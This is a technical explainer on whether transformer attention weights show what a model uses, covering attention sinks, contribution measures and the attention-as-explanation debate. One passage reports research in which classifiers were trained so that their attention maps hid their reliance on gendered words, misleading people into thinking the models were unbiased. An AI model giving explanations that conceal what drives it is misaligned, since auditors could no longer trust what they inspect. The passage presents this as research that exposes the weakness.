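A large weight on the first token is poor evidence that the token's content matters. This is easy to overlook when a text starts with a real word instead of an opening marker. Barbero and colleagues found that in models trained without a marker, the first token still became a sink in 65 per cent of heads. If a prompt to such a model begins with "Paris", much of the weight on "Paris" would probably have gone to any other word in that position.

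A common remedy is to leave out the sink and rescale the remaining weights so that they sum to 1 again. If s is the sink, each other weight becomes

αᵢⱼ / (1 − αᵢₛ)

If token 1 in the running example is treated as the sink and removed, rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 turns 0.245 and 0.090 into 0.731 and 0.269. This makes small weights visible on a heatmap and keeps their ratios, so comparisons between the remaining tokens in one row stay valid.

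But rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 hides how active the head was. Suppose one head has weights of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30, and another has 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. After removing the first token and rescaling, both rows read 0.67 and 0.33, although the first head took 90 per cent of its mixture from those two tokens and the second took 3 per cent. Averaging rescaled maps over heads makes the problem worse, because nearly inactive heads then count as much as active ones. Leaving out the first token (the sink) without rescaling avoids this, as does printing its weight beside each row.

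The rescaled map also doesn't show what the model would do without the sink. Xiao and colleagues in effect tested this by dropping the first tokens from memory. Softmax automatically rescaled the remaining weights, and the model's predictions collapsed. Removing one token may also not remove the whole sink. Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 11.88 with one initial token kept and 9.59 with four, which suggests that it spreads the sink over several positions. Full stops that act as sinks will also stay in the map and look like content.

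For a head like the apostrophe head, the sink's weight may be the most informative number in the row, because a drop in that weight means the pattern the head responds to is present.

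## How much does an attended token contribute to a head's output?

In the running example, token 1 has two-thirds of the attention weight, but its contribution points mostly opposite to the head's output. Token 1 adds (−0.133, 0), while the output is (0.36, 0.27). If token 1's value were zero, the output's length would increase from 0.45 to 0.56.

A token's contribution to a head's output depends on its attention weight, the length of its projected value vector, and that vector's direction relative to the output. An attention map shows only the weight. Attention sinks with short value vectors are the best-known case where the weight is misleading, but the projected value vectors of ordinary tokens also differ in length and direction.

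### Weight times length

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring the length of each term, αᵢⱼ |ṽⱼ|, instead of the weight alone. The projected values in the running example have lengths 0.2, 2 and 3, so the terms have lengths 0.13, 0.49 and 0.27. By this measure, token 2 now ranks first and token 1 last.

They applied this measure to BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the standard deviation of the projected values' lengths averaged 22 per cent of their mean, and in the most uneven head the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Earlier studies had found that the separator markers in BERT's input receive a lot of weight. For these markers, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so short values largely cancelled the large weights. For ordinary tokens the correlation was −0.06, so the weight was almost no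 help in predicting the length.

Rarer words also had longer projected values (a rank correlation of 0.75), but rarity was almost uncorrelated with attention weight (0.06). BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words through their values, and an attention map cannot show this.

Translation offers a test with known answers, because people can mark which German word corresponds to which English one. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English model and matched each English word to the German word with the largest weight, or with the largest weight times vector length. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 per cent with weights alone and 25.0 per cent with length included. GIZA++, a program built for this task, had an error rate of 21.0 per cent. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5 per cent with weights alone and 60.4 per cent with length included. Including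 length helps, but most layers do not line up words in either case.

The mismatch also matters for methods that save memory by discarding tokens with low weights. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) found that weights and projected values pick out different tokens in Mistral-7B-Instruct, and that the projected values vary more in deeper layers.

### Adding direction

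The lengths of the three terms in the running example add up to 0.89, but the output is only half that long because token 1's term opposes token 2's, and token 3's is at a right angle to both. Cunningham and Cirone account for this with contribution weights, which measure how much of the output each token supplies in the output's direction.

Taking the dot product of both sides of oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ ṽⱼ with oᵢ and dividing by |oᵢ|² gives

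1 = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ,  where cᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ (oᵢ · ṽⱼ) / |oᵢ|²

The contributions of all tokens therefore sum to 1, like the weights, but each one can be negative or greater than 1. Writing the dot product in terms of the angle separates the three factors:

cᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ × (|ṽⱼ| / |oᵢ|) × cos(oᵢ, ṽⱼ)

| Token | Weight | Weight × length | Length relative to output | Cosine with output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
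| 1 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.45 | −0.80 | −0.24 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 4.47 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 6.71 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Token 2 supplies most of the output with a quarter of the attention weight, and token 3 supplies more than a third with 9 per cent.

A token's contribution depends on what the other tokens add. If token 2's value were (−2, 0), token 1 would contribute +0.18 with its weight and value unchanged. A token can also affect the output when its contribution is zero. Suppose two tokens have equal weights and the values (2, 0) and (−2, 2). The output is (0, 1) and the first token's contribution is zero, but removing its term would change the output to (−1, 1). Contributions can also become very large when the terms nearly cancel, because the formula divides by the squared length of the output, which is then small.

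Cunningham and Cirone also define a version for a whole layer, which replaces the head's output with the sum of all the heads' outputs. The contributions then sum to 1 over all heads and tokens together, so the tokens in a head that adds almost nothing to the layer's output have only small contributions.

An earlier measure, from *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), uses the distance between a token's transformed vector and the output. Cunningham and Cirone object that a distance cannot distinguish a token that reinforces the output from one that opposes it. But they did not include this measure in their experiments, so they have not shown that their own works better in practice.

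### Ranking tokens and removing them

Cunningham and Cirone tested whether contribution weights find the tokens that matter to a model. They compared four measures:

- the attention weight
- the weight times the length of the projected value
- the same product divided by the length of the layer's output
- the absolute value of the contribution to the layer's output

Because the last measure ignores the sign, a token that strongly opposes the output ranks as highly as one that strongly supports it.

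For each measure, they averaged a token's score over all the positions that could attend to it. They then set the projected values of the highest-ranked tokens to zero, one layer after another, so that each change affected the layers above. If the measure is good, this should raise the model's perplexity sharply. They also ran the test with the lowest-ranked tokens, where a good measure should leave perplexity almost unchanged. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B on texts of up to 512 tokens from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

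On GSM8K, contribution weights did best in both tests, for every model and every share of tokens removed. Raw attention weights did worst. Multiplying by length helped, dividing by the output's length added a little more, and including direction brought the largest improvement. The order was much the same on FineWeb-Edu. Cunningham and Cirone also removed low-ranked tokens while Llama-3.1-8B worked on benchmarks such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. They could remove more tokens before accuracy fell when they ranked the tokens by contribution weight.

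These results exclude sinks, because Cunningham and Cirone never removed a token whose vector had a cosine above 0.95 with the opening marker's. When they allowed sinks to be removed, taking out the tokens with the largest attention weights made the models collapse at once, while using contribution weights produced a more gradual decline. They see this as a fault of attention weights, which rank meaningless tokens as the most critical. But the test is supposed to favour measures whose top tokens do a lot of damage when removed, and by that standard attention weights would have scored better. The published ranking is good evidence about tokens with content, but it doesn't settle how to rank sinks.

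Removal experiments also suit measures that include the value vector. Setting a token's value vector to zero changes the head's output very little if the vector was already short, however large the token's weight. Zeroing the value vector is therefore a fair test of the token's contribution, but deleting the word from the text is a different intervention because it also changes the weights of all the other tokens.

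### How well the weight predicts the contribution

To find out which factor matters most, Cunningham and Cirone fitted a separate straight line to predict the contributions in Llama-3.1-8B from each factor and each product of two factors. They used 5 million sampled values from 32 FineWeb-Edu texts. The table gives the percentage of the variance in contribution that each line explains. The product of all three factors would explain 100 per cent by definition.

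| Predictor | All tokens | First token only | All except the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5.5 | 7.9 | 44.9 |
| Relative length | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Cosine with output | 3.6 | 51.8 | 2.8 |
| Weight × length | 48.9 | 15.7 | 57.9 |
| Weight × cosine | 30.5 | 61.1 | 83.4 |
| Length × cosine | 2.0 | 72.5 | 2.1 |

Over all tokens, the weight alone explains almost none of the variance in contribution. The first token often has the largest weight but a small contribution, so no single line can fit both it and the other tokens. With the first token excluded, the weight is the best single predictor but explains less than half of the variance. Weight and direction together explain 83.4 per cent. The results on GSM8K were similar, at 45.5 per cent for the weight alone and 86.3 per cent for both together.

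Direction has an advantage partly because of how it is measured. A token with a large term pulls the output towards its own value, which raises the cosine between that value and the output. The high figure therefore doesn't mean that direction is a separate cause that could be measured before the head computes its output.

The weight also predicts the other two factors poorly. On a logarithmic scale, its correlation was −0.29 with relative length and 0.15 with the size of the cosine.

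### Sinks that oppose the other tokens

In LLaMA-1B, the first token received 63 per cent of the weight on average and supplied 24 per cent of the layer's output. For LLaMA-8B, Cunningham and Cirone report 71 and 14 per cent. (They print exactly the same figures for the 3B model, so one of those two rows is probably a copying error.)

Cunningham and Cirone found that the first token's value is short and points away from the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's projected value had an average cosine of about −0.2 with those of later tokens, which averaged about +0.2 with each other.

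This opposition changes how a sink switches a head off. Let s be the sink's projected value, α its weight, and w the average of the other projected values under their rescaled weights. The output's squared length is then

|o|² = α²|s|² + 2α(1 − α) s · w + (1 − α)²|w|²

If s · w is negative, the middle term shortens the output, and the output is shortest at a sink weight below 1. This happens in the running example if token 1 acts as the sink and the ratio between the weights on tokens 2 and 3 stays fixed. As token 1's weight rises, the output shrinks to a length of 0.09 at a weight of 0.90, then grows to 0.2 when token 1 has all the weight.

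The evidence is mixed on whether models depend on this small opposing vector. When Cunningham and Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value to zero in layers 2 to 30 of the 8B model, perplexity on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens rose steadily. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports instead that setting the first token's value to zero reduces performance only negligibly. Both findings can hold if the rise in perplexity was small, and the effect may also differ between models.

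Cunningham and Cirone suggest that the other values share a direction, so their many small weighted terms add up to a drift, which the sink cancels. As evidence, they show that when the sink's value is zero, the outputs of nearly inactive heads fall within the cone of directions that contains 90 per cent of the other values. But an average of vectors from a narrow cone has to lie in that cone, so this result follows mostly from geometry. The rise in perplexity is better evidence that the sink's value is useful, although it doesn't show that the value's direction is the reason. Rotating the value without changing its length would test that.

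Models that process both images and text show how far apart weight and contribution can be. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, measured the combined term of all the image tokens that act as sinks, relative to the length of the head's output:

| Models | Sinks' share of attention within the image | Length of their term relative to the output | Cosine between outputs with and without them |
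|---|---|---|---|
| Four models with full attention | 0.29–0.77 | 0.03–0.16 | 0.98 or more |
| Three Gemma-4 models | 0.62–0.80 | 1.00–1.20 | 0.02–0.67 |

In the models with full attention, these sinks have value vectors less than a tenth as long as a typical image token's, and removing them barely changes the output's direction. In Gemma-4, a family of Google models, the sinks have value vectors of ordinary length and dominate the output. These sinks occur in layers that attend only to a limited window of recent tokens and so cannot attend to the usual sink in the text.

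The sink token in the text contributes more to the head's output than its short value vector suggests. In the four models with full attention, its term in the weighted sum was 38 to 66 per cent as long as the output. A short value vector that receives nearly all the weight can still make up much of the output, because the output is also short.

### Different weights, same output

Even an exact record of a head's output may not determine its attention weights. Suppose token 3 in the running example had the same value as token 2, (2, 0). The output would be

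0.665 × (−0.2, 0) + (0.245 + 0.090) × (2, 0) = (0.54, 0)

The last two weights affect the output only through their sum. Weights of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245 give the same output as the original weights, and so do 0.665, 0.335 and 0. Everything after the head would be identical, including the model's prediction, but some of these attention maps would give more weight to token 2 and others to token 3. Contribution weights don't remove the ambiguity, because token 2 contributes 0.91 under the original weights and 0.34 if the two tokens exchange theirs.

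Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, prove that such alternatives exist whenever a text is long enough, even if no two values are equal. Take a set of changes δⱼ to the weights that satisfies

Σⱼ δⱼ = 0 and Σⱼ δⱼ ṽⱼ = 0

The new weights still sum to 1 and give the same output. Softmax weights are all positive, so small enough changes keep them positive. If each value has d entries, the two conditions amount to d + 1 equations, which leaves at least n − d − 1 independent ways to change the weights in a text of n tokens. With 64 entries per value and 512 tokens, that is 447. The weights in the original running example can't change this way, because its three values form a triangle and each point in a triangle corresponds to only one set of weights. Adding a fourth token would make such changes possible.

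Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and call the rest effective attention. In the example with equal values, the weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 become −0.013, 0.133 and 0.133. Tokens 2 and 3 now have equal weights, and token 1's weight is close to zero because its value vector is so short. In BERT, the peak of attention on separator markers in the middle layers also disappeared, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' length-based findings. But effective attention can be negative and need not sum to 1, so it can no longer be read as a share.

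Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that a head may be unable to produce the alternative weights. Queries and keys with 64 entries can generate only score tables with a rank of at most 64, meaning that every row is a combination of the same 64 rows. They constructed 1,000 alternative attention maps for each of a sample of film reviews 66 to 128 tokens long, and every map needed a score table with a rank above 64.

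This is a gap in the earlier argument, though randomly constructed maps can't show that no suitable alternative exists. Bhardwaj and colleagues themselves conclude that the weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues thought, but still not unique. Their objection doesn't affect the case of two tokens with the same value, since swapping the tokens' keys swaps their weights in every row and leaves the rank unchanged.

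Conversely, a head can move different information even when its attention weights are similar. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) copied internal vectors from one run of a model into another to examine how the model reassembles words split into several tokens. Copying from three heads in an early layer closed 39 per cent of the gap between the runs. Almost all of this effect came from the value vectors at one position, while copying the queries, keys or attention patterns made a negligible difference.

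### From a head's output to the prediction

A token can contribute much of an attention layer's output but little of the resulting vector, because the model adds that output to the vector already at the position. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) measured how much of the resulting vector comes from other positions. For BERT-base, they calculated 97 per cent from attention weights alone and 85 per cent when they included the lengths of the projected values. The figure fell to 22 per cent when they also counted the existing vector, and to 19 per cent when they added layer normalisation. These shares are for single layers, so information from other tokens can still build up over the model's 12 layers.

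The feed-forward network then transforms the result. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) accounts for this step by setting one token's value to zero and measuring the change in the whole layer's output. This measurement still does not show which parts of the output later layers use. If they use only the second entry of the running example's output (0.36, 0.27), everything they use comes from token 3, which has 9 per cent of the attention weight.

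## Do attention weights explain a prediction?

The best-known dispute over this question began with two papers. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show which words are responsible for a model's prediction and concluded that they largely don't. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this conclusion depended on a narrow definition of explanation and on weights that no trained model had produced.

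Most of the experiments on both sides used recurrent networks with a single attention layer, not transformers. The typical model is a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text forwards and backwards and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. The attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, and a classifier makes its prediction from the weighted average. Such a model has one weight per word, so researchers don't have to choose between heads or layers. But each hidden state already contains information from the surrounding words, as the running representation in a transformer does.

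### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drove the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An attention map can be plausible without being faithful. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a review of the dispute, describes an experiment that produced such maps on purpose. Pruthi and colleagues trained classifiers on gender-biased texts and penalised any attention to gendered words such as pronouns. The models still relied on those words, but the attention maps no longer highlighted them, which misled people into thinking the models were unbiased.

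An attention map can also be faithful but unconvincing to most people, as when a classifier relies on punctuation and the map highlights the commas. Jain and Wallace asked only about faithfulness.

### Comparing weights with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace expected faithful weights to agree with other measures of a word's importance. They also expected that replacing the weights with very different ones would change the prediction.

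They trained models to classify film reviews, news stories, newsgroup posts, tweets and hospital discharge summaries. They trained others to answer questions about a text or to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Besides the BiLSTM, they tested a simpler averaging model, which processes each word separately before the attention layer averages the results. Most of their figures use an older scoring formula, but the scaled dot product gave comparable results.

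They measured a word's importance in two ways. The gradient gives the change in the prediction for a tiny change in the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out effect is the change in the prediction when the word is removed. They compared each measure with the attention weights using Kendall's rank correlation, the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 0.40 means that, leaving ties aside, the two measures rank 70 per cent of pairs in the same order.

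| Dataset | Words per text | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging model, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 179 | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
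| Diabetes (discharge summaries) | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN (questions about news articles) | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow?) | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

The figures are averages over texts, given as a range where the classes differ. In the BiLSTM, the correlations were positive but modest. On every dataset except SNLI, gradients and leave-one-out effects agreed better with each other than with the attention weights.

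Kendall's correlation counts every pair of words equally, and most pairs in a long text join two words that hardly matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that this adds noise. They answer that the same noise should lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out effects, and should affect the averaging model as much as the BiLSTM. This is a good answer, though they concede that the weights might still identify the few most important words.

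The averaging model's gradient correlations are high partly because, with the attention weights held fixed, each word's gradient is its weight times another factor. The leave-one-out comparison doesn't have this problem, and the averaging model's correlations were still higher than the BiLSTM's there, by about 0.375 on average. Jain and Wallace therefore suspect that the recurrent network lowers the BiLSTM's correlations. It mixes information between words before the attention layer, so a large weight on the hidden state at "waste" may reflect other words in the review.

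### Very different weights, same prediction

To test the other property, Jain and Wallace kept a trained model's hidden states fixed and changed only its attention weights. For one negative film review, the model gave a large weight to "waste" and predicted a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the probability at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the probability by a median of only 0.006. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

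For each text, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the prediction by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights that have no word in common. For many texts, the difference was close to 0.69. The main exception was the records of patients with diabetes, which tend to contain a few decisive words. Moving the weight away from those words did change the prediction.

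The running example shows why such weights are easy to find. Suppose a classifier adds the two entries of the output (0.36, 0.27) and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. The total is 0.63, but weights of 0.742, 0 and 0.258 give the same total, and so do 0.624, 0.376 and 0. The first set would suggest that token 2 is irrelevant, and the second that token 3 is. As the previous section explained, several sets of weights can produce the same output vector in a long text. Even more sets can produce the same two-class prediction, because it depends on only one number. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that 179 weights together determine this number for an average IMDB review.

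### Removing the largest weights first

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran an easier test, asking whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance, whatever words those states represent. Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics or predicted the star ratings of reviews. Some had attention over words and others over sentences. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed.

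Removing the largest weight nearly always affected the model's output more than removing a random one. But in recurrent models with attention over sentences, removing the largest weight changed the decision in only about 9 to 14 per cent of texts. The researchers found this surprising because these models typically have ten or fewer sentences to attend to.

They then removed weights one after another until the decision changed. Removing the largest weights first often took fewer removals than a random order, but it did worse than ordering the weights by their gradients. A weight's gradient measures how much a small increase in that weight would strengthen the decision. They tested 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences before the final attention layer. In every one, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the weight order did.

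This result can occur because attention weights have no sign, so they don't show whether a token supports or opposes the decision. In the running example, the entries of the three values add up to −0.2, 2 and 3, so token 1 opposes the "positive" decision and the other two support it. Removing token 1, which has the largest weight, raises the total from 0.63 to 2.27. Removing token 2 next raises it to 3, and the decision never changes. The gradients equal the same three sums, so removing tokens in gradient order removes token 3 and then token 2, which leaves a total of −0.2 and flips the decision.

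An attention weight is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word supports or opposes a decision. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that large weights might mark whatever influences the model towards any class, which their test doesn't measure. Some of the gap between the two orders may therefore come from what the test measures.

How far a model mixes information before the attention layer also mattered. Decisions changed after fewer removals when each hidden state drew on only a few neighbouring words. In models with no mixing, the weight order did about as well as the gradient order, or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's result for the averaging model.

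### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing but objected to the swapped weights. They argued that a model computes its attention weights from the hidden states, using a layer trained together with the rest of the model, so researchers can't treat the weights as free parameters to replace after training. Jain and Wallace bypassed that layer and chose new weights separately for each text. They had not shown that any single model would produce such weights across a whole dataset.

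"Attention is not not Explanation" rejects the demand that an explanation be unique, and says attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". The original weights aren't false or meaningless just because other weights would have led to the same prediction.

These objections defeat one of Jain and Wallace's conclusions but not the other. A map that highlights "was" explains the film review's classification less well than one that highlights "waste", because the model gave "waste" the largest weight. But shuffling the weights to see whether the output changes is an ordinary ablation, which doesn't require the new weights to be ones the model could have produced. If shuffling barely changes the prediction, then the prediction didn't depend on "waste" getting the largest weight. People who say that the model classified the review as negative because it attended to "waste" usually mean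 that the prediction did depend on that.

The exchange continued in blog posts, which Jain and Wiegreffe summarise in their joint talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023). Jain agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention shows which one the model used. He also agreed that researchers should study the attention layer as a whole, but asked why, in that case, they print heatmaps of a handful of examples.

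### Four tests and their results

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests that researchers can run on their own models, and applied them to BiLSTMs on two-class tasks. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. The word-by-word model in the lower rows is a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB | AG News | 20 Newsgroups |
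|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 | 0.964 | 0.942 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 | 0.960 | 0.934 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 | | |
| Word-by-word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 | | |
| Word-by-word, own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 | | |
| Word-by-word, BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 | | |
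| Word-by-word, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 | | |

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a BiLSTM whose attention weights were always equal. It did almost as well as the ordinary model on AG News and 20 Newsgroups, so they dropped both datasets, on the grounds that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations on 20 Newsgroups, and those figures are therefore weak evidence about models that do need attention. The correlations were still modest on the other datasets, where this objection doesn't apply.

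**Random seeds.** They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much this alone changes the attention weights. The weights hardly changed on SST but varied widely for patients without diabetes. This makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less remarkable, but it doesn't make the original weights more trustworthy. If a model's attention weights depend heavily on its starting values, an attention map partly reflects those values. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also found very unstable weights on the diabetes data and warned that they could lead to misinterpretations.

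**Frozen weights in a simpler model.** In this test, the word-by-word model used the BiLSTM's attention weights for each text. It did better with these than with weights it had learned itself, and on the diabetes data it scored 0.753, compared with 0.404 for equal weights. The BiLSTM's weights therefore tend to fall on words that are informative about the answer. This is good evidence that the weights aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a word can be informative without being what the BiLSTM relied on. The weights also come from a network that has processed the whole text. A BiLSTM that has already detected that a review is negative could put its weight on the negative words, which would help the simpler model without explaining how the BiLSTM detected this.

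**Adversarial training.** Instead of choosing new weights text by text, they trained a second BiLSTM to copy the predictions of the original while attending to different words. For each text, training minimised

change in prediction − λ × difference in attention weights

where λ sets how strongly training rewards different weights. On IMDB, with λ at 0.001, the average divergence from the original weights reached 0.615 out of a possible 0.69, and the F1 score was 0.905, as good as the original's. On the diabetes data, a divergence of 0.41 cost nothing, but at 0.65 the score fell from 0.775 to 0.690. On SST the weights could change almost without limit at hardly any cost, even though they had been stable across random seeds. Stable weights are thus no proof that the predictions depend on them.

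So a single trained model can produce very different weights and nearly the same predictions, at least on some tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this "should provide pause" to anyone looking for one true, faithful interpretation in the weights. The weights differed less than in Jain and Wallace's search, though. For a review praising "brilliant and moving performances", the search put all the weight on one word, while the trained adversary spread it over several.

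They also gave the adversary's weights to the word-by-word model, which did worse on SST and IMDB than it did with equal weights. They conclude that the weights from ordinary training capture something meaningful that the adversary's weights lack. But adversarial training pushes weight away from the words that the original model favours, so the resulting weights were always likely to work poorly in a model that sees one word at a time.

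The adversary scored 0.815 on SST, while the word-by-word model scored 0.592 with the same weights. The adversary's predictions must have depended on hidden states at uninformative words, and those states must have contained information from elsewhere in the sentence. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion about the recurrent network.

### How much of the first argument survives

The weak correlation between attention weights and other measures holds up as a finding about BiLSTMs. Its implications are less certain, because no measure of importance is known to be correct. Jain and Wallace themselves don't treat gradients as ground truth. According to Bibal and colleagues, Neely and colleagues compared attention with several standard explanation methods, found only slight agreement among all of them, and concluded that agreement should not be the test.

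The claim that very different attention weights can give the same prediction holds for trained models on several classification tasks, but there is little evidence for it elsewhere. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that adversarial training failed to produce different weights on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

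Vashishth and colleagues suggest that the effect of changing attention weights depends on the task. In a task with a single text, such as judging a film review, attention mostly acts as a gate on the hidden states, so changing the weights does little harm to performance. In translation or question answering, the model has to use one text to select parts of another, so changing the weights damages its performance.

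The CNN questions fit this account, although their rank correlations were among the lowest. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that shuffling the weights was much more disruptive for these questions than in the classification tasks. The shuffling result is more trustworthy here than the rank correlations, because an article averages 761 words and only a few bear on the question. A rank correlation therefore mostly compares words that don't matter.

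"Attention is not explanation" is too strong as a general claim, even for recurrent networks. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, trained BiLSTMs with an added incentive to keep each hidden state close to its own word. On SST, an ordinary model and one of these models scored almost the same with intact weights (84.2 and 83.5), but shuffling the weights lowered their scores by 5.0 and 18.0 points respectively. With another version of the incentive, adversarial weights were also harder to find on nearly every dataset. How faithful the weights are therefore depends on the rest of the model and on the task.

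### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone would use attention to explain a prediction. They observe that most of the disputed work aims to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Researchers have designed saliency methods specifically for that goal. Some multiply a word's gradient by its input vector, some average gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and others delete words and measure the effect.

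Saliency methods usually cover the whole computation from the input words to the prediction, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle. Attention isn't much more convenient either, since computing a gradient takes one line of code. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients directly.

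Bastings and Filippova's argument is hard to answer for the question they pose, and it doesn't depend on who was right in 2019. Bibal and colleagues reply that models learn attention anyway, so it would be useful if it also served as an explanation, and that the dispute has led to better methods. Neither point gives a reason to expect attention to be more accurate. Bastings and Filippova themselves raise the stronger reservations. Some saliency methods give unreliable results, a text with missing words may be unlike anything in the training data, and scores for single words cannot describe how words work together.

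### What the weights leave out in a one-layer model

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, replace the experiments with a derivation. They study a transformer classifier with a single attention layer, in which one special token attends to the text and a linear layer turns the heads' outputs into a prediction. With one head, and with w for the weights of that final layer, the prediction is

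f = Σⱼ αⱼ (vⱼ · w)

The gradient of f with respect to the vector xⱼ of a token in the text is

∂f/∂xⱼ = αⱼ W_V wᵀ + αⱼ (vⱼ · w − f) W_K qᵀ / √d

Changing a token changes its value, which gives the part with W_V. It also changes the token's key, which moves attention towards or away from the token and gives the part with W_K. This shift in attention affects the prediction only if the token's own term, vⱼ · w, differs from the average f. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed, so their gradients include only the counterpart of the W_V part.

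Both parts contain αⱼ, which is why gradients and attention weights are related at all. But both parts also depend on the final layer, and the attention weight doesn't. If vⱼ · w is negative, a large attention weight counts against the prediction, and if vⱼ · w is zero, the token adds nothing to the sum.

Lopardo and colleagues derive a similar result for LIME, a method that replaces random sets of words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. For long texts without repeated words, a word's LIME score is approximately

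βⱼ ≈ 3/2 × (αⱼ vⱼ · w − α′ⱼ v′ⱼ · w)

Here α′ⱼ and v′ⱼ are the weight and value of the placeholder at that position. For the classifier in the running example, αⱼ vⱼ · w is negative only for token 1, which has the largest attention weight. Lopardo and colleagues show a real text in which "popular" had both the highest average and the highest maximum attention over heads, but neither LIME nor any of the gradient methods ranked it as the most important word.

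They conclude that such methods provide more insight than attention weights. The derivation shows that the weights omit the sign of a word's effect and everything that happens after the attention layer. This doesn't mean that gradients or LIME are faithful in deeper models, where these formulas no longer hold. Even in the one-layer model, a LIME score depends on the choice of placeholder.

### Different meanings of "explanation"

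Defenders of attention often have a different kind of explanation in mind. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that some researchers define an explanation as a plausible account of a decision, like the reasons people give for their actions afterwards. Under that definition, an explanation can be good even if others are possible, and the way to test an attention map is to ask people whether it is plausible. Jain and Wallace, by contrast, wanted to know how responsible each word was for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that, for that purpose, it is reasonable to require that an explanation be the only one.

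Another defence of attention concerns what a head does in general. Bibal and colleagues cite studies of BERT and GPT-2 in which particular heads regularly link verbs to their objects or attend to particular parts of speech. They count this as a global explanation, one that describes the model's behaviour as a whole. Bastings and Filippova agree that the role of attention is worth studying. But a head that reliably links verbs to their objects can still have no effect on a given prediction, so this evidence doesn't answer Jain and Wallace's question.

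Bibal and colleagues see promise in supervised attention, which trains a model to attend to the words that people marked as important. In several of the studies they review, this also improved the model's performance. Supervised attention should make attention maps more plausible, but a separate test is needed to tell whether it makes them more faithful. Pruthi and colleagues also trained their models to produce the desired maps, and those maps concealed what the models were using.

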